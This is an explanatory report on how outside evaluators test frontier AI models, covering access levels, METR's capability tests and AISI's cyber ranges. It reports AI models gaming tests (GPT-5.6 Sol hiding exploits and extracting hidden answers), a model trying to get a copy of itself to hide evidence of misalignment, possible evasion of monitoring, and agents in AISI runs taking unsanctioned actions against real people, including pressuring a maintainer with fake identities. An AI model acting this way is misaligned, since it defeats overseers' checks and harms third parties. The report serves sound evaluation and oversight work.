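# External evaluation of frontier AI models: what outside evaluators can access and what they can verify

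## Who evaluates frontier models from outside, and what access they can have

In external evaluation of frontier AI models, people outside an AI company test its most capable models or check its claims about them. The company, or developer, trains the model and decides who may use it and how. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. The paper concentrates on closed models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) stay on the developer's servers. Everyone else uses such a model through a chat product or an API, which lets other software send it text and receive its output.

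External evaluators mostly look for large-scale dangers. They test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it could carry out long projects without supervision, and whether it would do so against its instructions. Developers cite the results in their pre-release risk assessments and usually summarise them in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model.

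Nearly all outside evaluation needs the developer's permission. The developer and evaluator usually negotiate scope, access and publication in a confidential contract. What the evaluator can conclude therefore depends on what the developer agreed to show.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

People use the terms in this field loosely, and Brundage and colleagues define them most clearly. They define evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Verification is narrower and confirms whether one specific claim is true. For example, testing whether a model can attack a server is evaluation, while checking a developer's claim about how much computing power it used in training is verification. "Assessment" covers either or both.

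In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims in order to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues also require "deep, secure access to non-public information". Little of the work outsiders had done by January 2026 would meet this definition. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance and put the best existing practice on the lowest. They knew of no established precedent for an outside assessment of a developer's risk culture or internal processes.

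Internal testing is done by the developer's own staff, who know the model better than any outsider and have far more time and computing power, but who work for a company that wants to release a product. Public benchmarks are published sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and anyone can run them on a released model without the developer's permission. They cannot show how the model behaves with its safeguards off, or how the developer decided to release it. A benchmark's questions may also have leaked into the training data, which is why SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, keeps some of its test questions entirely private and compares a model's scores on those with its scores on the rest.

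Developers have their own account of what outsiders are for. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, sorts the work into three functions:

- Confirmation: the outsider checks the developer's own tests, by running them again, by reviewing their design, or by reviewing the whole argument from results to safety conclusion.
- Robustness: the outsider applies methods of its own choosing, including deliberate attacks on the safeguards.
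- Supplementation: the outsider lends expertise or extra hands to the developer's team.

A system card may credit an outside organisation for any of these, but supplementation is not really a check on the developer. Each form of confirmation misses different problems. Re-running a test can expose a faulty scoring method, but the evaluator needs a near-identical model and the original prompts and scoring rules, and even then the model's answers vary from run to run. A reviewer of test designs might notice that a set of hacking exercises measures puzzle-solving more than real offensive skill, but would miss a bug that appears only when the test runs. Someone who reviews the whole argument works from documents that describe safeguards as designed, which may not be how they operate under stress.

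The Frontier Model Forum and Brundage et al. agree that outside evaluators need some non-public material, but they disagree on how much. The Forum would have developers provide "only the minimum information necessary". Brundage et al. want evaluators to get more access when the public is meant to place more confidence in the result.

### The evaluators

Few organisations do this work, and most of them specialise.

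- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that measures how well models carry out substantial tasks on their own. It also reviews developers' risk reports and investigates incidents. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers have given it access and free tokens (the units of text in which they meter use).
- Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its users and developer did not give it.
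- Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for studying the behaviour of AI systems. Conrad Stosz, who works there, is first author of AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions that a forum of evaluators has adopted.
- SecureBio tests biological capabilities and the safeguards around them. It asks for its costs in some engagements with companies and takes no money in others, and says that it discloses which.
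- Redwood Research, a non-profit, studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they misbehave. It has worked with METR on incidents and monitoring at OpenAI.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before and after release, with cyber attack among its main subjects.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is its American counterpart, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began as the US AI Safety Institute.

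Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop tests for frontier models, and founded ARC Evals inside the Alignment Research Center, a safety non-profit, as TIME reported. In the first half of 2023 ARC Evals tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release, and that December it became the independent METR. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* noted that METR seemed to have had no special access after those two models. The UK government's institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and that August OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. METR later began to examine developers' own evidence as well as their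 models. Its *Updates* for October 2025 include a review of OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, a model with public weights, and a review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and in August METR published an investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. By mid-October 2026 six METR employees had hardware, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported.

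### Three dimensions of access

"Access" can mean a login to a chat product or a desk in the developer's office. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three dimensions: the model, information about the model, and time.

The most basic form of model access is black-box access, in which the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. The released version of a model refuses many dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers may screen both the question and the answer, so a poor result can reflect these safeguards rather than the model's ability. The developer can therefore switch off the classifiers or supply a helpful-only model, one without the training that produces refusals. It can also share the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, which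 helps the evaluator tell whether the model failed or refused.

Grey-box access adds some information about the model's internal workings, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each next piece of text. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator who draws a hundred samples has only about a one in ten chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can directly calculate how likely that exact wording is. Charnock and colleagues also classify fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access. This further training can bring out abilities that prompts alone don't reveal.

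With white-box access, evaluators can inspect and alter the model's activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text) and its gradients (which indicate how a change in the model would change its output). They can also retrain the model towards a goal they define. Drawing largely on experiments with open-weight models, Charnock and colleagues expect evaluations with this level of access to be the most accurate.

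Papers define the access labels differently, so the same arrangement can sound deeper in one paper than in another. Charnock and colleagues treat chain of thought and helpful-only models as extras within black-box access. Brundage and colleagues count chain of thought as grey-box, and they put helpful-only models and custom fine-tuning in a separate "outside-the-box" category, together with training data, source code, logs and documents. Listing what the evaluator received is safer than relying on the label.

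The second dimension of access is information. Charnock and colleagues divide it into training data, the configuration of the deployed system, the developer's internal evaluations, and its safety measures, and they grade disclosure of each as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For internal evaluations, a minimal disclosure is a yes-or-no statement about the results. A substantial disclosure adds the method, sample size and statistical uncertainty, and a comprehensive one includes full reports and transcripts. Brundage and colleagues, who consider whole companies, add records of computing use, approval emails, board minutes and staff interviews.

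Evaluators are also limited by time and computing power. External evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In that time an evaluator can run its existing tests, but can seldom design new ones, build software that lets the model use tools properly, or repeat a failed run. A longer window causes delay, and the developer may keep changing the model during it and release something different from what the evaluator tested. Brundage and colleagues list several problems that can reduce the time evaluators have in practice: very low limits on the rate of queries, faults that appear only after hours of testing, and developers who update a model halfway through or substitute a weaker version when their servers are busy, without telling the evaluator. They think limited time and resources may be the largest single barrier to rigorous work.

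More of one dimension of access only partly makes up for less of another. Evaluators who can see log-probabilities can make more precise estimates from fewer samples, which saves time. But a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, is very hard to find from outputs alone, even with the full training data.

### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues use these dimensions to define three access levels, AL1 to AL3. They intend the levels to match three interpretations of the "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires.

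| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Black-box queries; versions from different points in training; helpful-only version; chain of thought; classifiers on or off | AL1 plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, log-probabilities, control over sampling, classifier responses | AL2 plus activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a custom goal, full access to classifiers |
| Information | Outline of training topics; system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and tools; statements about internal tests; design and performance of safeguards | AL1 plus non-public tool and data settings, detailed evaluation methods | AL2 plus breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, staff access rules |
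| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor update or low-risk model | Significant jump in capability | Step change in capability, or a release decision that rests on the result |

METR's 2025 work with OpenAI illustrates parts of AL1. METR could read the model's chain of thought, and OpenAI gave it an attestation (a formal statement) that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. The nearest example of AL2 is a pair of arrangements in which OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK and US government institutes several versions of their classifiers, along with classifier scores, details of the safeguards' architecture and lists of known weaknesses. AL3 had no example among closed models in January 2026. Researchers had used its methods, such as disturbing the activations directly instead of rewording the prompt, only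 on models with public weights.

The lowest level, AL1, is more demanding than its summary, "black-box model access and minimal information", suggests. It requires at least 20 business days, about four times what the evaluators of the two Claude Sonnet models had. It also includes chain of thought, which evaluators rarely received, according to Brundage and colleagues. AL1 therefore looks more like a collection of the best terms that different developers had offered at different times than a description of ordinary practice in early 2026. Charnock and colleagues worked from public documents and acknowledge that private arrangements may differ.

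Charnock and colleagues also judge AL2 to be "clearly within reach", but developers hold back, partly for security reasons. Someone with log-probabilities can work out details of a model's architecture, and an evaluator who has found a way around a classifier has a method that attackers would want. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys that March. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but the theft of a key to an unreleased helpful-only model would have been more serious. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, records of every file opened, and rooms on the developer's premises where evaluators read documents. Each of these takes staff time, which is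 the developers' other constraint.

### What an evaluator may have to check

How much access an evaluator needs depends on the claim they are checking. Five kinds of claim come up repeatedly, and good evidence for one may be nearly useless for another.

Claims about capability concern what a model can do at its best. One success proves that a model can do something, but repeated failures may only mean that the evaluator did not try hard enough. A claim that a model cannot do something dangerous therefore needs strong elicitation, which means drawing out the most the model can do. According to TIME, METR's early tests for self-replication used the best prompts METR could find, useful tools and extra training on the component skills. If the model still came nowhere near success, METR could be fairly confident that it would not self-replicate in the real world. Helpful-only versions, fine-tuning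 and time all help with elicitation. The tasks must also resemble the dangerous activity, because a model that knows a lot of microbiology may still be no use to someone trying to make a weapon.

Propensity is what a model tends to do when it is free to choose. Evaluators studying it want to test the version people will use, in situations that look real, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rates of deception could have reflected either good conduct or awareness of the evaluation. Outputs alone cannot show which explanation is right. Chain of thought helps if the model reasons openly about being tested, and so do records of its behaviour in ordinary work, which only the developer holds.

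To judge how strong safeguards are, an evaluator needs people skilled at attacking them and a model with the safeguards switched on and configured as they will be for users. This is one reason SecureBio asks for two versions of a model, one close to the product and one without safety filters or safety training. The Frontier Model Forum says testers should also get a list of known vulnerabilities, so that they do not spend time rediscovering them, and a clear policy on what the model should refuse. A safeguard that survives testing may still fail later, because the result depends on the testers' skill and patience, and many more people will try to break it after release.

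Evaluators cannot verify claims about the company's conduct by questioning the model. To find out whether the developer ran the tests its policy requires, who approved the release, and whether anyone objected, they need logs, emails, minutes and interviews. The hard part is establishing that the developer has left out nothing that matters, which Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem. Where evaluators cannot see the evidence, the developer may offer an attestation, as OpenAI did to METR. An attestation puts the company on record, but evaluators still have to trust it. Financial auditors have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud despite long experience and legal backing, and Brundage and colleagues conclude that AI auditors must either exclude some kinds of deception from what they promise or obtain unusually deep access.

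Finding the cause of an incident requires the most access. Investigators can establish what an AI agent did from logs and transcripts, but the reason it was disposed to act that way may lie in its training. In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, METR set out what an outside investigator would need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the list includes the ability to run every model involved and to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and automated searches of the training data for similar episodes. For a more thorough answer, METR proposes ablations, experiments that remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. These come closest to showing causation rather than just association, but they require the developer to retrain a model.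 METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

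## A ten-day capability test: METR and Claude Opus 5.5

The most common form of external evaluation is a short test over an API in the weeks before release. METR ran one in September 2026 on Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model for long programming and professional tasks. METR had access for 10 business days, and Anthropic included METR's summary in the system card when it released the model on 22 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names a second outside evaluator, Frontier Design.

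The test concerned AI research and development (AI R&D). If models could do most of the work of building better models, AI might advance faster than the developer's safety work and faster than everyone else could respond. METR (2026) tried to assess two claims: that using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic, and that AI had already dramatically accelerated it while Anthropic was developing the model.

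Anthropic did not pay for the work. METR drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit. METR signed off on the final text, so it could have refused to endorse a version it thought misleading.

### The tasks and the result

METR called its evaluation preliminary and used five tasks to test the model's capabilities. One, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, tests conceptual reasoning with a dataset of rated arguments. Another, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, is a constrained version of a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. The contest's goal is fixed and only the training method may change, so each improvement is a small piece of real AI research. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

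METR had already used the contest to compare earlier models with people. It interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each past improvement. Both methods gave an estimate of roughly 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500, for a one per cent speed-up, though METR considers the figure very uncertain. It then let six models spend up to $10,000 per run on a version that people had already heavily optimised. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 also seemed to make progress, but METR checked and found that their apparent gains were random noise.

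Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5* reports that METR found Opus 5.5 moderately better than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, with no sudden jump. On long tasks, the model showed weaknesses that a human specialist would probably avoid. METR thought it unlikely that Opus 5.5 could fully automate AI R&D.

Full automation is a much higher threshold than either of the two claims. A model that cannot replace a research team may still make the team much faster, because people can supply what the model lacks. The second claim is about a company's recent past, which an evaluator can hardly observe by setting tasks for a model. In a July post on measuring AI's contribution to research, METR (2026) noted that faster progress can be seen only after the developer has built the better model, and that an evaluator must then separate AI's share from the effects of human work and extra computing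 power. Weeks after the Opus 5.5 test, METR staff with far deeper access at Anthropic concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR said it did not set out to verify whether Anthropic complied with any threshold in its own policies, and did not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether its aims and conduct match what its developer intends. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic concludes that Opus 5.5 is far from substituting for its researchers and that internal measures do not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. It adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". That is accurate but weak support, because a model with moderate gains and trouble on long tasks would be consistent with a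 wide range of research speeds. METR's test has no bearing on Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 is its best-behaved model so far, which rests on the company's own audit. Anthropic acknowledges that current evaluations cannot find every potential failure before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

### From failed tasks to "cannot cause this harm"

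A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, which covers the prompt's wording, the available tools, the number of attempts, the spending limit and any extra training. Most elicitation mistakes lower the score, so a failure is weaker evidence than a success.

Refusals are the simplest example. SecureBio compared a pre-release model with others on tests of human pathology and molecular biology. Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35 and 90 per cent of the questions in these datasets, but scored higher than the pre-release model on the questions they answered. An evaluator who marked each refusal as a wrong answer would have ranked them far too low. Correcting for refusals is also imperfect, since the questions a model agrees to answer may be easier than the rest.

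The harness, the software that passes instructions to the model, runs its commands and returns the output, can also affect the results. A model may do badly in an unfamiliar harness because it misuses the tools, and an evaluator with ten days has little time to find that out. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied a guide for outside assessors on setting up the harness of Codex, its coding agent.

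When evaluators want to tell the public that a model cannot cause a particular harm, they usually start by working out what the harm would require, such as weeks of unsupervised engineering. They then build easier tasks that need the same skills and try hard to get the model to complete them. If it fails by a wide margin, they infer that it would also fail to cause the harm, even if somebody later found a better prompt or harness.

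The inference is strongest when the tasks are easier than causing the harm. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises METR's software tasks as unrealistic, quoting METR's own account of how they differ from ordinary work. A program can score every task automatically, which leaves less room for open-ended judgement. No other AI agents take part, few tasks involve a scarce resource, and few penalise mistakes. Witkin concludes that success on such tasks is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace human workers. Naam makes a similar case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's internal data. In those data, the length of the tasks that AI completes in real research grows much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's results predict.

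These objections mostly count against claims that a model *can* do real work. They strengthen the argument from inability, because a model that fails a tidy, forgiving task will probably fail a messy one too. That argument can still fail if a person helps the model through the steps it cannot manage alone, or if the harm needs less skill than the evaluators assumed. It also no longer applies once models pass the tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, by which time the company's models had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests. Anthropic then judged their capability mainly from an internal survey of 16 staff.

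### One model, three scores

METR's best-known measurement is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on each task in its suite, then runs the model on the same tasks. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve relating the model's chance of success to how long the task takes a human. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. According to Understanding AI, GPT-2 could handle tasks that take people about two seconds, and GPT-5 could handle tasks that take about three hours. One task in the suite, speeding up trade-execution software with custom code for graphics chips, takes human programmers about eight hours.

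In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended on how it treated cheating. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same harness, though it thinks the wording of the prompts and instructions can also affect the rate.

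| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows because it cheated instead. Counting it as success gives credit for skills the task was not meant to measure, although safety evaluators should care whether a model can break into a hidden test suite. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for placing the curve. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more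 than five years of full-time human work.

METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI R&D and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it relies much more on the developer's numbers than on METR's own test.

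The problem persists. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models' capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to build, and someone has to measure how long people take to complete them. A task that takes an expert a month also takes the model longer to attempt, so an evaluator with ten business days can fit in few such runs.

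### Time and access in 2025

Two weeks was fairly normal the previous year. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, collected the terms each company gave its outside testers in 2025. Much of its information comes from the companies' own survey answers. The times are the longest that any evaluator received, so the typical evaluator may have had less. The table uses the institute's data for the four developers that described the depth of access in most detail.

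| Developer and model | Longest continuous access | Deepest model access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Over 2 and up to 3 weeks | Helpful-only or base model | Needs OpenAI's approval if based on pre-release testing |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Over 3 and up to 5 weeks | Black-box, safety filters off | Google DeepMind's staff write the reports |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Over 5 weeks | Helpful-only or base model | After company review or redaction |
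| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | No figure | Helpful-only or base model | Free after release |

A long testing period did not guarantee a report that outsiders could use. xAI gave evaluators the most time but did not name them. Google DeepMind paid its evaluators and did not name them either. OpenAI named nine, including METR, SecureBio and the British and American government institutes, but made the final decision on what appeared in its system card. The institute found no mention of external testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. METR had 10 business days to test Opus 5.5, which was more than the week or so that evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had received, but half the minimum that Charnock and colleagues propose for their lowest access level.

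Evaluators can avoid these terms only by testing models that are already public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports since 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen).

### Facts that an API does not reveal

Even with more time, an evaluator who only sends prompts cannot see how the developer trained the model. This matters because evaluators often save effort by reasoning from results for the previous model. In November 2025 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR had found earlier that further small steps beyond GPT-5 were unlikely to pose risks through automated AI R&D or through a model that copies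 itself and acts beyond anyone's control. It judged the new model to be such a step, with no change to its architecture, training incentives or available actions that would matter for these risks.

Testing through the API could support the horizon estimate, but only OpenAI could know about the architecture and training. METR had faced the same difficulty with GPT-5 that August, and sought assurances from OpenAI about facts it could not observe. OpenAI gave METR an attestation as part of their work that year. Such assurances take little effort to obtain, and the evaluator can use them to identify where its argument depends on the developer, though their value depends heavily on how precisely the evaluator words the question. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) included requests for assurances in a wider plan to assess whole companies, using information they supplied alongside METR's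 own tests.

By the time of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI was giving METR more than assurances. It provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, updated answers to a questionnaire about risk, and information about incidents inside the company. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says both sides informally understood that the review was for confidential material, and that it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

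METR had concentrated on capability, but it also used the incidents to reason about alignment. GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR found this reassuring, because a company that catches such behaviour would probably also catch worse, such as a model that systematically seeks power or pretends to share its developer's aims. This reasoning holds only if the worse behaviour would be as easy to see. Some of the incidents suggest otherwise, since the model had tried to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misalignment, and METR saw it reason at length about the test environment.

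So if monitoring detects bad behaviour less often in a later model, the developer might have removed the behaviour, or training might have taught the model to evade the monitoring. METR says that evaluators cannot determine which has happened through a traditional pre-deployment evaluation, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

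## Testing for cyber and biological misuse

Evaluators who test for misuse try to find out whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Some of the knowledge they need is secret, because governments classify much of what they know about weapons and few organisations publish details of their defences. Government institutes have an advantage because their staff can hold security clearances and consult intelligence agencies. For example, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built its hardest simulated network, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the security design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

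Institutes can also test versions of models that the public never gets. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, developers treat the institute as a trusted tester and let it switch off the classifiers that block cyber attacks. The results are still relevant to public models because attackers may find a way around the safeguards. They also matter because open-weight models, whose safeguards are much easier to remove, quickly catch up with closed ones. In mid-2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

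### Voluntary agreements

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, test unreleased models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its arrangements with both institutes this way, and AISI describes its work with Anthropic the same way. AISI signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a collaboration with Microsoft on high-risk capabilities and safeguards in May 2026. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access. By the end of that year, they had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

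These agreements don't let either institute compel a developer to hand over a model, whereas EU law gives the European Commission its own evaluation powers. A developer that dislikes an institute's findings could stop cooperating. AISI has still published unwelcome results, including one about OpenAI's flagship model less than a month after its release, but outsiders can't tell what a less dependent institute would have asked for. The institutes don't need an agreement to test open-weight models. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of one of these, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability.

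### A 32-step network attack

AISI tests individual hacking skills with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But a real attack involves dozens of steps across several machines, and a model that is good at each step may still fail to complete the whole attack. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end.

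One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from the first survey of the network to complete control of it. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. AISI records how many steps each model completes, so it can compare models that don't finish. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. It averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI expected better results with more tokens.

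A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported on a newer checkpoint (version) of Mythos Preview and on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table also includes Zero Energy, a harder range whose results AISI published in December.

| Range | Model | Results published | Complete solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
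| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

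Each model had only ten attempts at The Last Ones, so the rise from three successes to six could easily be chance. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial systems, is better evidence of improvement, because no model had completed it before. A developer can keep a model's name but change the model enough within weeks to make an institute's report on it out of date.

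AISI also estimates a time horizon for cyber tasks, much as METR does for software, but at 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. How much better is unclear, because both models almost always solved the longest tasks in the set, even though AISI had limited them to 2.5 million tokens per task. Only six of the tasks take a person eight hours or more.

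### What a simulated network leaves out

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower both start with the attacker already inside the network. According to AISI, they have no active defenders or defensive tools, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

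Zero Energy comes closer to a well-defended network because it has much stronger security controls, including software that monitors each machine for malicious activity, and AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI had planned to use the range for several months, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, but the models beat it the first time AISI tried them. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

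Even so, Zero Energy had no security team, human or AI, to respond to the attack. AISI had to turn off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well inside the simulation. Unlike most companies' networks, the simulated network was small and had no cloud services or real users. AISI also made a configuration error that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. The institute describes this as starting from "assumed compromise", as quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The runs therefore provide a lot of evidence about what these models can do inside a network, but much less about whether they could have broken in.

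Some real networks would be harder to attack than Zero Energy and others easier. Many organisations have old, forgotten machines and poor security habits. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. He said the results did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. The biggest unknown is how defenders would respond. An attack that runs for 15 hours gives a security team plenty of time to notice it, provided the organisation has a team and it is monitoring the network.

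Tests on real software avoid some of these problems. Irregular, a company that specialises in testing cyber capabilities, gives models real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several zero-days (flaws previously unknown to defenders) that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely used software. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category. GPT-6 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy therefore doesn't mean that it can break into every system.

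### When the test itself does damage

To measure a model's full hacking ability, evaluators have to give it tools, freedom and a target, and it may use the tools on something other than the target. In July 2026 AISI compared two cyber ranges by running seven models on them in 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI later found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs.

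Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 took at least one such action in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

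The agents were trying to solve the task AISI had set, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the simulated networks they could attack and named some systems that were off limits, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the task's scope. Agents also overstepped in runs where they had the right instructions, so the mistake can't fully explain their behavior.

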